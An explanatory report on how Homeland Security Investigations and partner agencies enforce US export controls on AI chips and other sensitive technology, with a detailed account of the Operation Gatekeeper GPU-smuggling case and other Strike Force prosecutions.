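# Homeland Security Investigations and the Disruptive Technology Strike Force

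## What the Strike Force is and what Homeland Security Investigations brings to it

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint effort of the US Justice and Commerce Departments to investigate and prosecute people who illegally transfer sensitive American technology to states such as China, Russia and Iran. The two departments launched it on 16 February 2023, with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) as partners. HSI is the criminal investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Strike Force draws its agents and prosecutors from existing agencies, and they use the powers their own statutes give them. These agencies bring far more export cases without the Strike Force's name than with it.

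### Export controls and AI chips

Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. The State Department licenses arms and other defence articles. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS implements through its Export Administration Regulations.

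Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, came under a China-wide licence requirement in October 2022. A second rule, effective 17 November 2023, adjusted the performance thresholds and added a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still stands, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

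However, licensing policy has loosened. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which made refusal almost certain. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review. Another law firm, Fenwick, gives the limits as total processing power below 21,000 (a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations) and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipping an H200 to China without a licence is still illegal.

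Enforcing such rules takes both licensing officers and detectives. Whether a shipment breaks the law depends on a technical finding, the licence determination, and agents can lose a case over it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described one such case. ICE had obtained search and arrest warrants in an investigation of a Chinese national after an initial State Department review found that the item was controlled. Nine months later a further review found that it was not, which ended the case. Licensing officers, however, cannot prove a crime by themselves, because a conviction requires evidence that the exporter broke the rules wilfully, and that evidence usually has to come from searches, undercover work and seized records.

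### The launch and the local cells

The Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* named two bodies to lead the strike force: BIS and the department's National Security Division, which supervises export-control and espionage prosecutions. Matthew Axelrod led for BIS and Matthew Olsen for the division. Their partners were the FBI, HSI and 14 US Attorneys' Offices (the federal prosecutors for particular districts) in 12 metropolitan regions: Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Phoenix, Portland, San Jose and Washington.

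The announcement named supercomputing, artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing equipment and materials, quantum computing and biosciences. It did not list semiconductors separately, though AI and supercomputing depend on them. The members were to prosecute export crimes, strengthen civil enforcement, work with companies and foreign governments, build cases from data analytics and intelligence, train field offices and tighten their links with the intelligence agencies.

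Three months later, Olsen put the number of local cells at 14 in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*. The Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* records that, in Phoenix in February 2024, the two leaders announced three more metropolitan areas and formally added the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), a Pentagon investigative agency. DCIS was added to protect technology in the US defence industry, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year in Review*. In April 2024 Kurland (2024), Axelrod's deputy, cited 17 locations in *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, whereas the summit readout lists 15 cells. Officials seem to have counted metropolitan areas on some occasions and prosecutors' offices on others, which would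 explain the difference.

A cell consists of experienced agents from the member agencies and prosecutors from the local US Attorney's Office. A group of analysts from several agencies supports the cells from Washington. Olsen says they look for gaps in enforcement and decide which work comes first. The agents investigate, the Justice Department can prioritize a case for prosecution, and BIS can act against the same network without waiting for a court. For example, in the first round of cases, in May 2023, prosecutors charged Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin, while BIS suspended the export privileges of both men, a Florida company, a Russian airline and a freight forwarder in the Maldives for diverting aircraft parts to Russia.

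BIS imposed that suspension through a temporary denial order, its quickest administrative tool, which cuts a party off from US exports for a limited, renewable period. In *Deputy Attorney General Monaco Delivers Virtual Remarks*, Monaco credited the Strike Force with such orders against 29 businesses by its first anniversary. A slower tool is the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence. Most nominations for the list come from BIS's enforcement analysts, often during an active investigation. Kurland put the number of listed Chinese parties at nearly 800.

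BIS can also fine companies. Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters, who now heads enforcement at BIS, thinks this is too low to deter violations. Large transactions can still lead to large fines. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the statutory maximum, for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List.

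### Who may search, seize and arrest

HSI's powers are older than HSI itself. After the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the government merged the investigators of the Customs Service, then part of the Treasury, with those of the Immigration and Naturalization Service. The name HSI dates from 2010, when ICE combined its offices for investigations, intelligence and international affairs, according to *From Mardi Gras to the Philippines* (2021), a fairly critical review by the Washington think tank CNAS.

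For exports, the customs authority HSI inherited matters most. Agents generally need a judge's warrant to open someone else's crate inside the country, but customs officers have long had wide discretion to search without one at the border. HSI agents exercise customs authority under Title 19 of the US Code, so if they suspect a pallet of servers at an air cargo terminal, they can open it before the plane leaves and detain it while licensing officers decide whether it needed a licence. Routine inspection is the job of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another agency in the same department, so in practice a CBP officer will often open the pallet and an HSI agent will take up the case.

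The legal basis for HSI's export enforcement is less straightforward than the agency's own account. ECRA's enforcement section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, although ICE's fact sheet *Counter-Proliferation Investigations* lists ECRA among the laws that HSI has statutory authority to enforce. The section's only provision on Homeland Security is a saving clause, subsection (k), under which nothing in the act limits the department's existing enforcement authorities. The earlier export statute, in the U.S. Code (2017), expressly authorised the Customs Service to search, detain and seize goods at ports, but Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018. HSI's power over dual-use goods therefore rests on general customs law and older seizure provisions, chiefly section 401 of Title 22, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) cites as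 the basis for customs officers to seize and detain exports. For arms, State Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) explicitly empower ICE and CBP officers to investigate, detain or seize.

BIS agents used to have weaker powers at the border than ICE agents. Under the 2014 regulation, they could inspect an exporting carrier only if Customs agreed. A GAO comparison in March 2012 found that ICE was the only one of the three investigative agencies that could search at the border without a warrant. ECRA then gave Commerce authority to inspect, search, detain and seize, carry firearms, execute warrants, make arrests, and run undercover operations, including by setting up businesses for them. In a November 2020 regulation, BIS interpreted these powers broadly, saying its agents may inspect and detain goods anywhere, including at the border, and may rely on court-recognised exceptions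 to the warrant requirement, including the one for border searches. In *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, Mancuso (2024), speaking for HSI at the same hearing as Kurland, still called the agency's customs authority unique. That is no longer quite true on paper, although ECRA does not mention warrantless searches and the 2020 regulation is BIS's own interpretation of the statute.

The FBI may investigate any federal crime that Congress has not assigned exclusively to another agency, and it has the mandate for export cases with a counterintelligence concern. FBI officials told GAO in 2012 that they saw export cases partly as a way to gain intelligence. At the time, the bureau also had secure networks and cleared staff that its partners lacked. None of BIS's field offices had a secure network of its own.

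| Power | HSI | BIS | FBI | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate dual-use exports | Yes | Yes | Yes | GAO, 2012 |
| Investigate arms exports | Yes | No | Yes | GAO, 2012; Code of Federal Regulations |
| Search at the border without a warrant | Yes | Yes, on its own reading of ECRA | No, as of 2012 | GAO, 2012; Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020 |
| Run undercover operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | GAO, 2012; U.S. Code |
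| Issue temporary denial orders | No | Yes | No | U.S. Code |
| Oversee counterintelligence export cases | No | No | Yes | GAO, 2012 |

If BIS can now search at the border too, HSI mostly adds broader legal authority and a larger presence abroad. Its agents enforce more than 400 federal statutes, including those on smuggling, money laundering and immigration fraud, so they can investigate a smuggler's money or visa as well as the goods. Berger (2024), then head of HSI, told a House subcommittee in *Oversight of Homeland Security Investigations* that the agency also works from 93 offices in 56 countries. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad that year. The comparison somewhat overstates HSI's advantage, since its staff overseas have many other duties. In Abu Dhabi, a hub for goods on their way to Iran, the HSI staff whom GAO's auditors met spent much of their time on visa security and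 less on exports.

### Overlap, duplicate cases and the 2024 memorandum

Three agencies can thus investigate the same shipment of chips, and they have hindered one another for decades. GAO's *Export Controls* (1993) called poor cooperation between Commerce and Customs the most serious impediment to effective enforcement, and Justice Department officials told the auditors that keeping two agencies with overlapping jurisdictions was wasteful.

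In 2006 GAO found that the problem persisted. In one case, FBI and BIS agents disagreed about whether a planned export deserved an investigation. The FBI went ahead without coordinating with BIS or ICE, arrested the exporter and held goods worth $500,000. The items turned out not to need a licence, and prosecutors brought no charges. ICE and the FBI had no formal agreement on export cases, and the one between Customs and Commerce dated from 1993, before the Department of Homeland Security existed. It required the agencies to work together when they discovered they were investigating the same target, but they could not always see each other's files, so they could not always tell when their investigations overlapped. Cooperation also depended heavily on personalities. Agents in one BIS office worked well with one ICE office but not with another, because of a quarrel some 15 years old.

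The government had tried to improve coordination among export enforcement agencies before the Strike Force. From 2007 the Justice Department encouraged prosecutors to form voluntary local task forces, and there were 19 by 2011. In 2010 President Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center by executive order. HSI leads the center, which exists largely to let agencies check whether another agency is already working on a case. The Strike Force added a common list of priorities and set up cells in places that the voluntary system had missed. In 2012 GAO had singled out Chicago and Dallas as cities where several agencies had export agents but there was no task force, and both were among the Strike Force's 12 regions in 2023.

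HSI and BIS signed a memorandum of understanding on 26 March 2024, though some later commentary misdates it to 2025. ICE's *HSI, US Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security Sign New* (2024) lists its aims as making better use of scarce investigators, reducing the chance of duplicate investigations, avoiding the dangerous situations that uncoordinated work can produce, and improving the odds of successful prosecution. Uncoordinated work can be dangerous when both agencies run undercover operations, for example, because one agency's supposed buyer may be dealing with the other's supposed seller.

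ICE also said the agreement draws on "additional authorities" under ECRA but did not list them. They may come from the 2020 regulation that lets BIS designate officials of other agencies to take enforcement action, which would give HSI agents a firmer legal basis than the saving clause does. However, the memorandum binds only its two signatories, which do not include the FBI, whose solo investigation went wrong in GAO's example.

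### How large the work is

The case for pooling agents rests partly on how few BIS has for its workload. Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, said BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts, while there were more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021, or over 200,000 for each agent. (The same speech dates the launch of the Strike Force to February 2022, a year too early.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads per officer, far more than at comparable agencies.

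In *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony given in July 2026 as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) counted 299 positions in the enforcement unit, not all of them agents, and asked Congress for 669. An agency asking for money has reason to stress its shortages, and GAO has found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan for determining how many people it needs. Still, a staff of roughly that size could not inspect 32 million exports.

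HSI has over 7,000 special agents. In fiscal 2023 it opened 1,503 export cases, and ICE reports 698 arrests, 292 convictions and 1,511 seizures for export violations. Berger put HSI's total that year at about 29,500 criminal investigations of all kinds, so roughly one in twenty involved exports, if the two counts are comparable. The partnership matters more to BIS. When the memorandum was signed, Axelrod said his office had worked more than 40% of its major cases jointly with HSI, though he did not define "major".

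HSI's export work is far larger than its Strike Force work. It led to 292 convictions in a single year, while all the Strike Force agencies together had publicly charged 25 Strike Force cases by December 2024, after nearly two years. Opened investigations, charged cases and convictions are different measures, and one case may have several defendants, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. Much of HSI's other export work has little to do with advanced technology. The cases featured in ICE's fact sheet, which run to January 2025, include rifles for the Sinaloa cartel, gun parts hidden in boxing equipment bound for Trinidad, Iranian oil, and laser welding machines for a Russian nuclear plant, and none of them concerns AI chips.

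## How agents and prosecutors build a chip-smuggling case

Operation Gatekeeper, which federal prosecutors in Houston announced on 8 December 2025, is an unusually well-documented chip case that HSI helped investigate. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, officials allege that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

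Hsu bought the chips through a shell company, Hao Global. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired the workers who covered up Nvidia's labels. Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly sent employees to inspect the disguised chips and helped invent a story to get the chips back from the government. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against them remain unproven. Two BIS agents set out the evidence in sworn affidavits, Fox (2025) against Yuan and O'Neill (2025) against Gong, each in a document titled *Criminal Complaint*.

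In its press release, the department credited the investigation to BIS's Dallas office, HSI Dallas and the FBI's New York and Washington offices, but not to the Strike Force. Gatekeeper is therefore a good example of how HSI and its partners work a chip case together, but it should not be counted as a Strike Force case.

### The first lead

A case can start with a supplier who reports an odd order or a bank that reports a suspicious payment to the Treasury. It can also start with shipping data, or when a US official visits a foreign buyer for an end-use check and finds that the servers are not there. BIS often gets the lead first because exporters already deal with it over licences. HSI can add leads from customs officers at ports and from its own fraud or money-laundering cases. A lead is not proof, but it has to give agents a particular buyer, shipment or building to investigate.

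Suppliers sometimes stop a sale themselves. In another chip case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a chipmaker could not verify the supposed end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. About two months later, the same buyer tried to order 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company. A buyer can try another supplier if the first refuses an order without telling anyone.

The Gatekeeper investigation had more than one starting point. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes a year-long investigation, which would mean it began near the end of 2024. In February 2025, BIS stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. On 10 May, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics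 company that leased a New Jersey warehouse and learned that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were stored there. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", and argued that BIS should be able to pay whistleblowers.

### Following the orders and the money

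Agents next have to show that the buyer named in the paperwork was not the real buyer. Any of the three agencies can subpoena invoices and bank records through a grand jury. HSI's authority over money laundering is useful because the payments themselves may be crimes.

Hao Global, which had been dormant since 2014, agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000 and gave vacant office suites as its business addresses. The supplier was Lenovo. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first order, 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each) for $10.8 million, was for an American end user, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina in November 2024 and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

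The payments for the second order were easier to trace. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million, and named a Thai AI company as the end user. The matching amounts and close timing are far stronger evidence linking the Chinese customer to the American purchase than a suspicious company name would be. Altogether Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, much of it through intermediaries in other Asian countries.

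The headline figure of $160 million is the value of the chips Hsu agreed to buy. Fox swears only that Hsu's company bought at least $60 million worth from the supplier. According to Click2Houston, investigators told reporters that about $50 million in chips reached China and that they had prevented the export of roughly $100 million more. Much of that $100 million seems to be chips that Hsu ordered but never received.

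### Comparing the filings with the goods

Exporters must file a description, a destination and other details in the Automated Export System for any export that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a licence. CBP runs the system, so HSI has easy access to it, although BIS agents can query it too. At this step, agents need to prove that the filing doesn't match the contents of the shipment.

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu began sending chips through warehouses around New York. Agents searched the export records of the shipping company that received the pallets and found filings, beginning on 12 March 2025, for "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". The filer had marked each shipment as needing no licence, left the export classification number blank and given an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The exporter on these filings was a company with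 a Colorado address. The address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and agents found no valid bank account for it.

A bill of lading from the same days in March listed three pallets of "adapter groups" for Fortune Global in Hong Kong, and the invoice described 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Those goods had already left, and no agent opened the boxes. Fox infers that they were Nvidia GPUs because the description matches the false one used on Hsu's other exports.

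### Detention and the undercover operation

On 12 May an undercover agent visited the New Jersey warehouse for about an hour and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of the workers told the agent in Mandarin that the new labels were for "export purposes". The next day the boxes were marked as containing adapters made in Taiwan. Agents now had the real product and its false description together, and BIS detained everything.

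Agents who step in before anyone has falsified anything may have only a lawful domestic sale, but if they wait too long, the chips will already be in Hong Kong. HSI can search at the border without a warrant, which gives agents a last chance to stop the chips at the airport. In New Jersey, agents acted while the goods were still in the warehouse.

They also kept the detention quiet, and the chips' owners concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. On 20 May a man connected with the buyers offered $1 million for the chips' return if his side could inspect the goods first. Yuan supplied six names, at least four of them employees of his company. On 27 May the six opened every box while undercover agents watched, and checked the contents against an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards and showed pictures of both the Nvidia and SANDKYAN labels. The buyers then wired $1 million to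 a Houston bank account that the government had set up. When three lorries came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents were there to detain them openly.

The ruse produced evidence that a seizure alone would not have. The people behind the shipment identified themselves, showed that they knew what was under the labels and paid for it. The Houston account probably also helped prosecutors bring a case about events in New Jersey before a Texas court.

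BIS sent a formal detention notice on 3 June to a lawyer for the supposed owner, another Colorado company. Within days Yuan's colleagues were circulating possible supply chains to present to BIS, along with a list of problems to fix. The list included that the Colorado company was "a shell company that cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS" and that contracts and correspondence for the invented sale did not exist yet. Yuan warned that the dates on the documents would not fit and that the manipulation would be obvious. Prosecutors can present this as evidence of a cover-up, though a defence lawyer might answer that Yuan was the one raising objections.

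Fox values the New Jersey goods at about $30.3 million and a later shipment at $663,000. With the $1 million payment, that comes to about $32 million, so the official total of $50 million must also cover other seizures, presumably including the Atlanta shipment.

### Witnesses, and what HSI did

Documents rarely show who gave the orders, so agents need witnesses who will talk. Witnesses also help agents get the search warrants they normally need for phones, email accounts and private offices.

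The logistics company's representative also gave agents photographs, delivery orders and details that identified three of the workers. One had entered the country unlawfully from Mexico, and agents arrested him in New York on 29 May for improper entry. After hearing his rights, he said Gong had hired him for four or five relabelling jobs, paid him in cash or by cheque, lent him a car and sent him addresses through a group chat of 20 to 30 people.

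An employee of Yuan's company helped agents follow a second batch, 85 older A100 GPUs stored at the company's office in Virginia. The employee removed the Nvidia labels as instructed and gave them to the agents, who then tracked the pallet to a warehouse in New Jersey. The packing slip listed a buyer in Germany on 3 June, but by 6 June the paperwork showed a flight to Taipei. BIS stopped the shipment and opened all 26 boxes four days later.

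The affidavits do not make clear which of these steps HSI took. Fox and O'Neill both name it as one of the three investigating agencies, and Fox lists it among his affidavit's sources of information. But both men work for BIS, and they credit the detentions and the 27 May operation to BIS. The undercover agent seems to have been from BIS too, since Fox writes that this agent and "another BIS agent" returned to the warehouse. They attribute many other steps only to "agents". The arrest for improper entry falls within HSI's immigration powers, but neither affidavit identifies the agency that made it. The suspects at first wrongly thought that the Department of Homeland Security had taken their chips, and discussed what their inspectors should tell it.

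### Choosing the charge

Prosecutors charged the three men differently. Yuan faces one count of conspiring to violate ECRA. The complaint against Gong cites section 554 of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers smuggling goods out of the country, and section 371, the general conspiracy law. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and to unlawful export activities, and the five-year maximum for the second count suggests it concerned false export information.

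| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy under ECRA | An agreement to break the export rules, which the defendant joined wilfully | 20 years | Yuan |
| Smuggling, section 554 | Knowingly or fraudulently exporting goods against any US law, or handling them before export knowing of that plan | 10 years | Hsu, Gong |
| Conspiracy, section 371 | An agreement to commit a federal crime, and an act by one member to carry it out | 5 years | Gong |
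| False export information, section 305 of Title 13 | Knowingly filing false or misleading details, or knowingly failing to file | 5 years | Apparently Hsu |

The Justice Department describes Gong's charge as conspiring to smuggle and gives the maximum sentence as ten years, which is the limit for smuggling itself. Conspiracy alone under section 371 carries a maximum of five years.

ECRA carries the longest sentence and a fine of up to $1 million, but prosecutors have to show that the item needed a licence for its real destination and that nobody had one. Section 554 covers exports that break any law or regulation, including the ban on false filings, so the charge can survive a classification dispute like the one that ended the ICE case described in GAO's 2006 report. It also covers anyone who conceals goods or helps to move them before an illegal export, which fits a man accused of running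 a labelling crew.

False filings can also support a conspiracy charge. In a Florida case brought in 2019, the section 371 conspiracy count against Yang Yang rested partly on misleading export information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*. Prosecutors can pursue more than one theory in the same case. A contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to conspiring to smuggle, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

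Sentences tend to be much shorter than the maximum. In the same Texas district, a judge sentenced a man to 63 months after a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate export control laws by sending guns to Iraq (U.S. Department of Justice, *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*). Another defendant received 30 months after pleading guilty to smuggling (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas man sentenced for attempting to illegally traffic firearms and ammunition*). Guns are an imperfect comparison for chips, but both terms are around a quarter of the statutory limit.

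Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. There seems to be no public report since then of a sentence for Hsu, or of a plea or verdict for Gong or Yuan, whom The Wire China described in early 2026 as awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

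### Proving intent

Unlike in most criminal cases, ignorance of the law can be a defence in export cases, because ECRA's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that people act wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they do not know which rule it breaks. Courts have generally taken the same approach to export crimes. A smuggler can therefore be convicted without having heard of 4A090, the export classification that covers the H200, but a shipping clerk who honestly believed the boxes held adapters should be acquitted. Under Section 554, which uses the seemingly weaker word "knowingly", prosecutors must still show that someone who only handled the goods before export knew the export would be illegal.

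Defendants rarely admit this knowledge, so prosecutors usually prove it by showing that the defendant lied. Hsu's false end-user certificates are strong evidence because a buyer who thought the sale was legal would have had little reason to invent an American customer. The government's evidence against Yuan includes messages in which a member of the group chat asked Yuan to make sure that the inspectors said nothing about China or where the goods were going, and Yuan replied "Alright".

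The government says Yuan joined the conspiracy on 21 May, eight days after BIS had taken the New Jersey chips. That timing does not defeat the charge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003) that a conspiracy does not end merely because the government has secretly made its goal impossible. The defendants in that case had come to collect drugs that police had already seized.

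The evidence of Gong's knowledge is more circumstantial. In the messages O'Neill quotes, Gong tells workers where and when to "stick labels" but doesn't mention licences or a foreign destination. The arrested worker said Gong never explained the job's purpose. The worker had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected that the job "was not a good thing", but that suspicion is not evidence of what Gong knew. A jury could still infer a great deal about Gong's knowledge from the systematic covering of Nvidia's name and barcodes.

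Prosecutors made their announcement on 8 December, the same day President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that the department must still prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time. That is legally correct, but a defence lawyer may well raise the policy change at sentencing.

### How cases fail or stall

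The most common loss in these cases is the chips themselves. By the time agents entered the New Jersey warehouse, Hsu's first order had been in Hong Kong for months, and filings for "adapters" bound for Canada had been submitted for two months. A conviction does not bring back chips that have already been shipped abroad, and without them prosecutors must use documents to prove what was in the boxes.

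Prosecutors often cannot bring suspects who live abroad to court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Several of the people Fox describes as directing the scheme work for companies in Shenzhen, Hong Kong or Beijing, but Hsu, Gong and Yuan all lived in North America. Extradition can take years even from a friendly country. In an export case in Austin, Greece extradited a Bulgarian defendant in August 2024. The judge sentenced the defendant to time served after 38 months in custody, while the defendant's father and another man remained fugitives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

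Evidence can also be hard to get. American banks can show that money arrived from Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, but the records of who put it there are held abroad, and prosecutors usually have to request them from the foreign government through a slow formal procedure. HSI's foreign offices can ask local police for help sooner, though prosecutors may still need the formal request to get records they can use at trial. Yuan's colleagues worried that naming a Singapore company as the seller would lead BIS to its bank transfers.

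Finally, agencies can disrupt one another's cases. The Gatekeeper ruse worked because the buyers believed a federal agent was a thief. If a second agency had been watching the same warehouse without knowing about the operation, it might have arrested the undercover agent or stopped the trucks a day early. The 2024 memorandum between HSI and BIS is meant to prevent this, but it works only if each agency tells the other about a target before undercover work begins.

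## The AI and semiconductor cases and who investigated them

The best evidence that a case belongs to the Strike Force is an official statement, such as a press release, speech or published list, that names the Strike Force in connection with that case. Circumstantial signs are not enough, because BIS and HSI agents worked together on exports long before 2023, and the National Security Division supervises export prosecutions whether or not the Strike Force is involved. The location of the court is also little help, since prosecutors in cities with a Strike Force cell bring ordinary export cases too.

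The credit line in a Justice Department press release names the agencies that investigated the case. If it lists HSI, HSI agents took part, though the line does not show how much they did. If HSI is missing, its agents probably had no major role. This test can miss cases, because a Strike Force cell may have worked on one without anyone announcing it.

### The official totals

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) lists 14 cases, of which seven concern Russia, four China and three Iran. Axelrod gave a total of 25 on 9 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement*, a review of calendar year 2024, reports 15 new cases that year and 26 since the strike force's launch.

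The 14 and the 15 cannot be added because their periods overlap. The first figure covers February 2023 to February 2024, and the second covers January to December 2024. Their sum, 29, is three too many, and the fact sheet dates three of its 14 cases to January or February 2024.

Even the total of 26 may be one too high. The fact sheet dates the charges against four Chinese nationals, accused of smuggling drone and missile parts to Iran, to January 2023, before the Strike Force existed. BIS lists the same charges among its work in 2024. If BIS has the year right, four cases overlap and the total is 25, as Axelrod said. Alternatively, the difference may be another case that prosecutors charged in the last three weeks of December.

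These totals are for charges, not convictions, and the first-year fact sheet reports only one guilty plea. The fact sheet lists all 14 cases by name, but BIS's review gives only the number of later cases. Axelrod identified one of the later cases, the November 2024 charges against a Virginia company and two of its executives over electronics allegedly shipped to Russia. The seven Russian cases in the first year also belonged to Task Force KleptoCapture, which enforces sanctions and export restrictions on Russia, so two task forces could claim the same prosecution.

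None of the 14 involves the GPUs that train AI models. The nearest are a case about self-driving cars and several about ordinary microelectronics.

### Stolen code, a wafer machine and a Russian network

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* describes the first five cases that the department attributed to the Strike Force. One defendant was Weibao Wang, a former Apple employee. Prosecutors allege that Wang took source code and other confidential information about autonomous systems, then went to work on self-driving cars for the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. Agents searched Wang's home, and Wang left for China. The February 2024 fact sheet reports no arrest. A trial is unlikely unless Wang returns.

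Wang's case involves trade secrets. According to Steptoe, only two of the first five cases included ECRA charges, and Wang's was not one of those two. The firm credits the FBI, BIS and HSI with cooperating on the five cases as a group, which does not establish that HSI worked on Wang's.

In September 2023, prosecutors charged Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen, with smuggling military-grade microelectronics to Russia through Hong Kong shell companies. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2024. The fact sheet lists the case as the Strike Force's, and Axelrod credited BIS's work with dismantling Marchenko's network. Neither mentions HSI in connection with the case.

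The best-known AI case came too late for the first-year list. In March 2024, agents arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. From May 2022 to April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account. The files described the hardware and software Google's data centres used to train large AI models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another, Zhisuan.

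When prosecutors expanded the charges against Ding in February 2025, the Justice Department said it had coordinated the action through the Strike Force. BIS's 2024 review lists Ding's arrest outside its Strike Force heading, but that is weak evidence that the Strike Force wasn't involved. The review also lists two other cases outside that heading that the Justice Department counts as Strike Force cases. One is against Ilya Kahn, accused of sending hundreds of thousands of semiconductors to a sanctioned Russian business, and the other is against an engineer accused of stealing missile-detection secrets.

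A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* records. On 20 August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that. Prosecutors had relied on investor presentations in which Ding cited China's national AI policy, and on his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. He applied at the end of 2023, months after the uploads.

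On 1 September 2026, the court sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Business Today (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

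In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up investor) and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under a 2023 law against foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the sanctions followed investigations by the Justice Department and the FBI. These accounts of the Ding case do not mention HSI.

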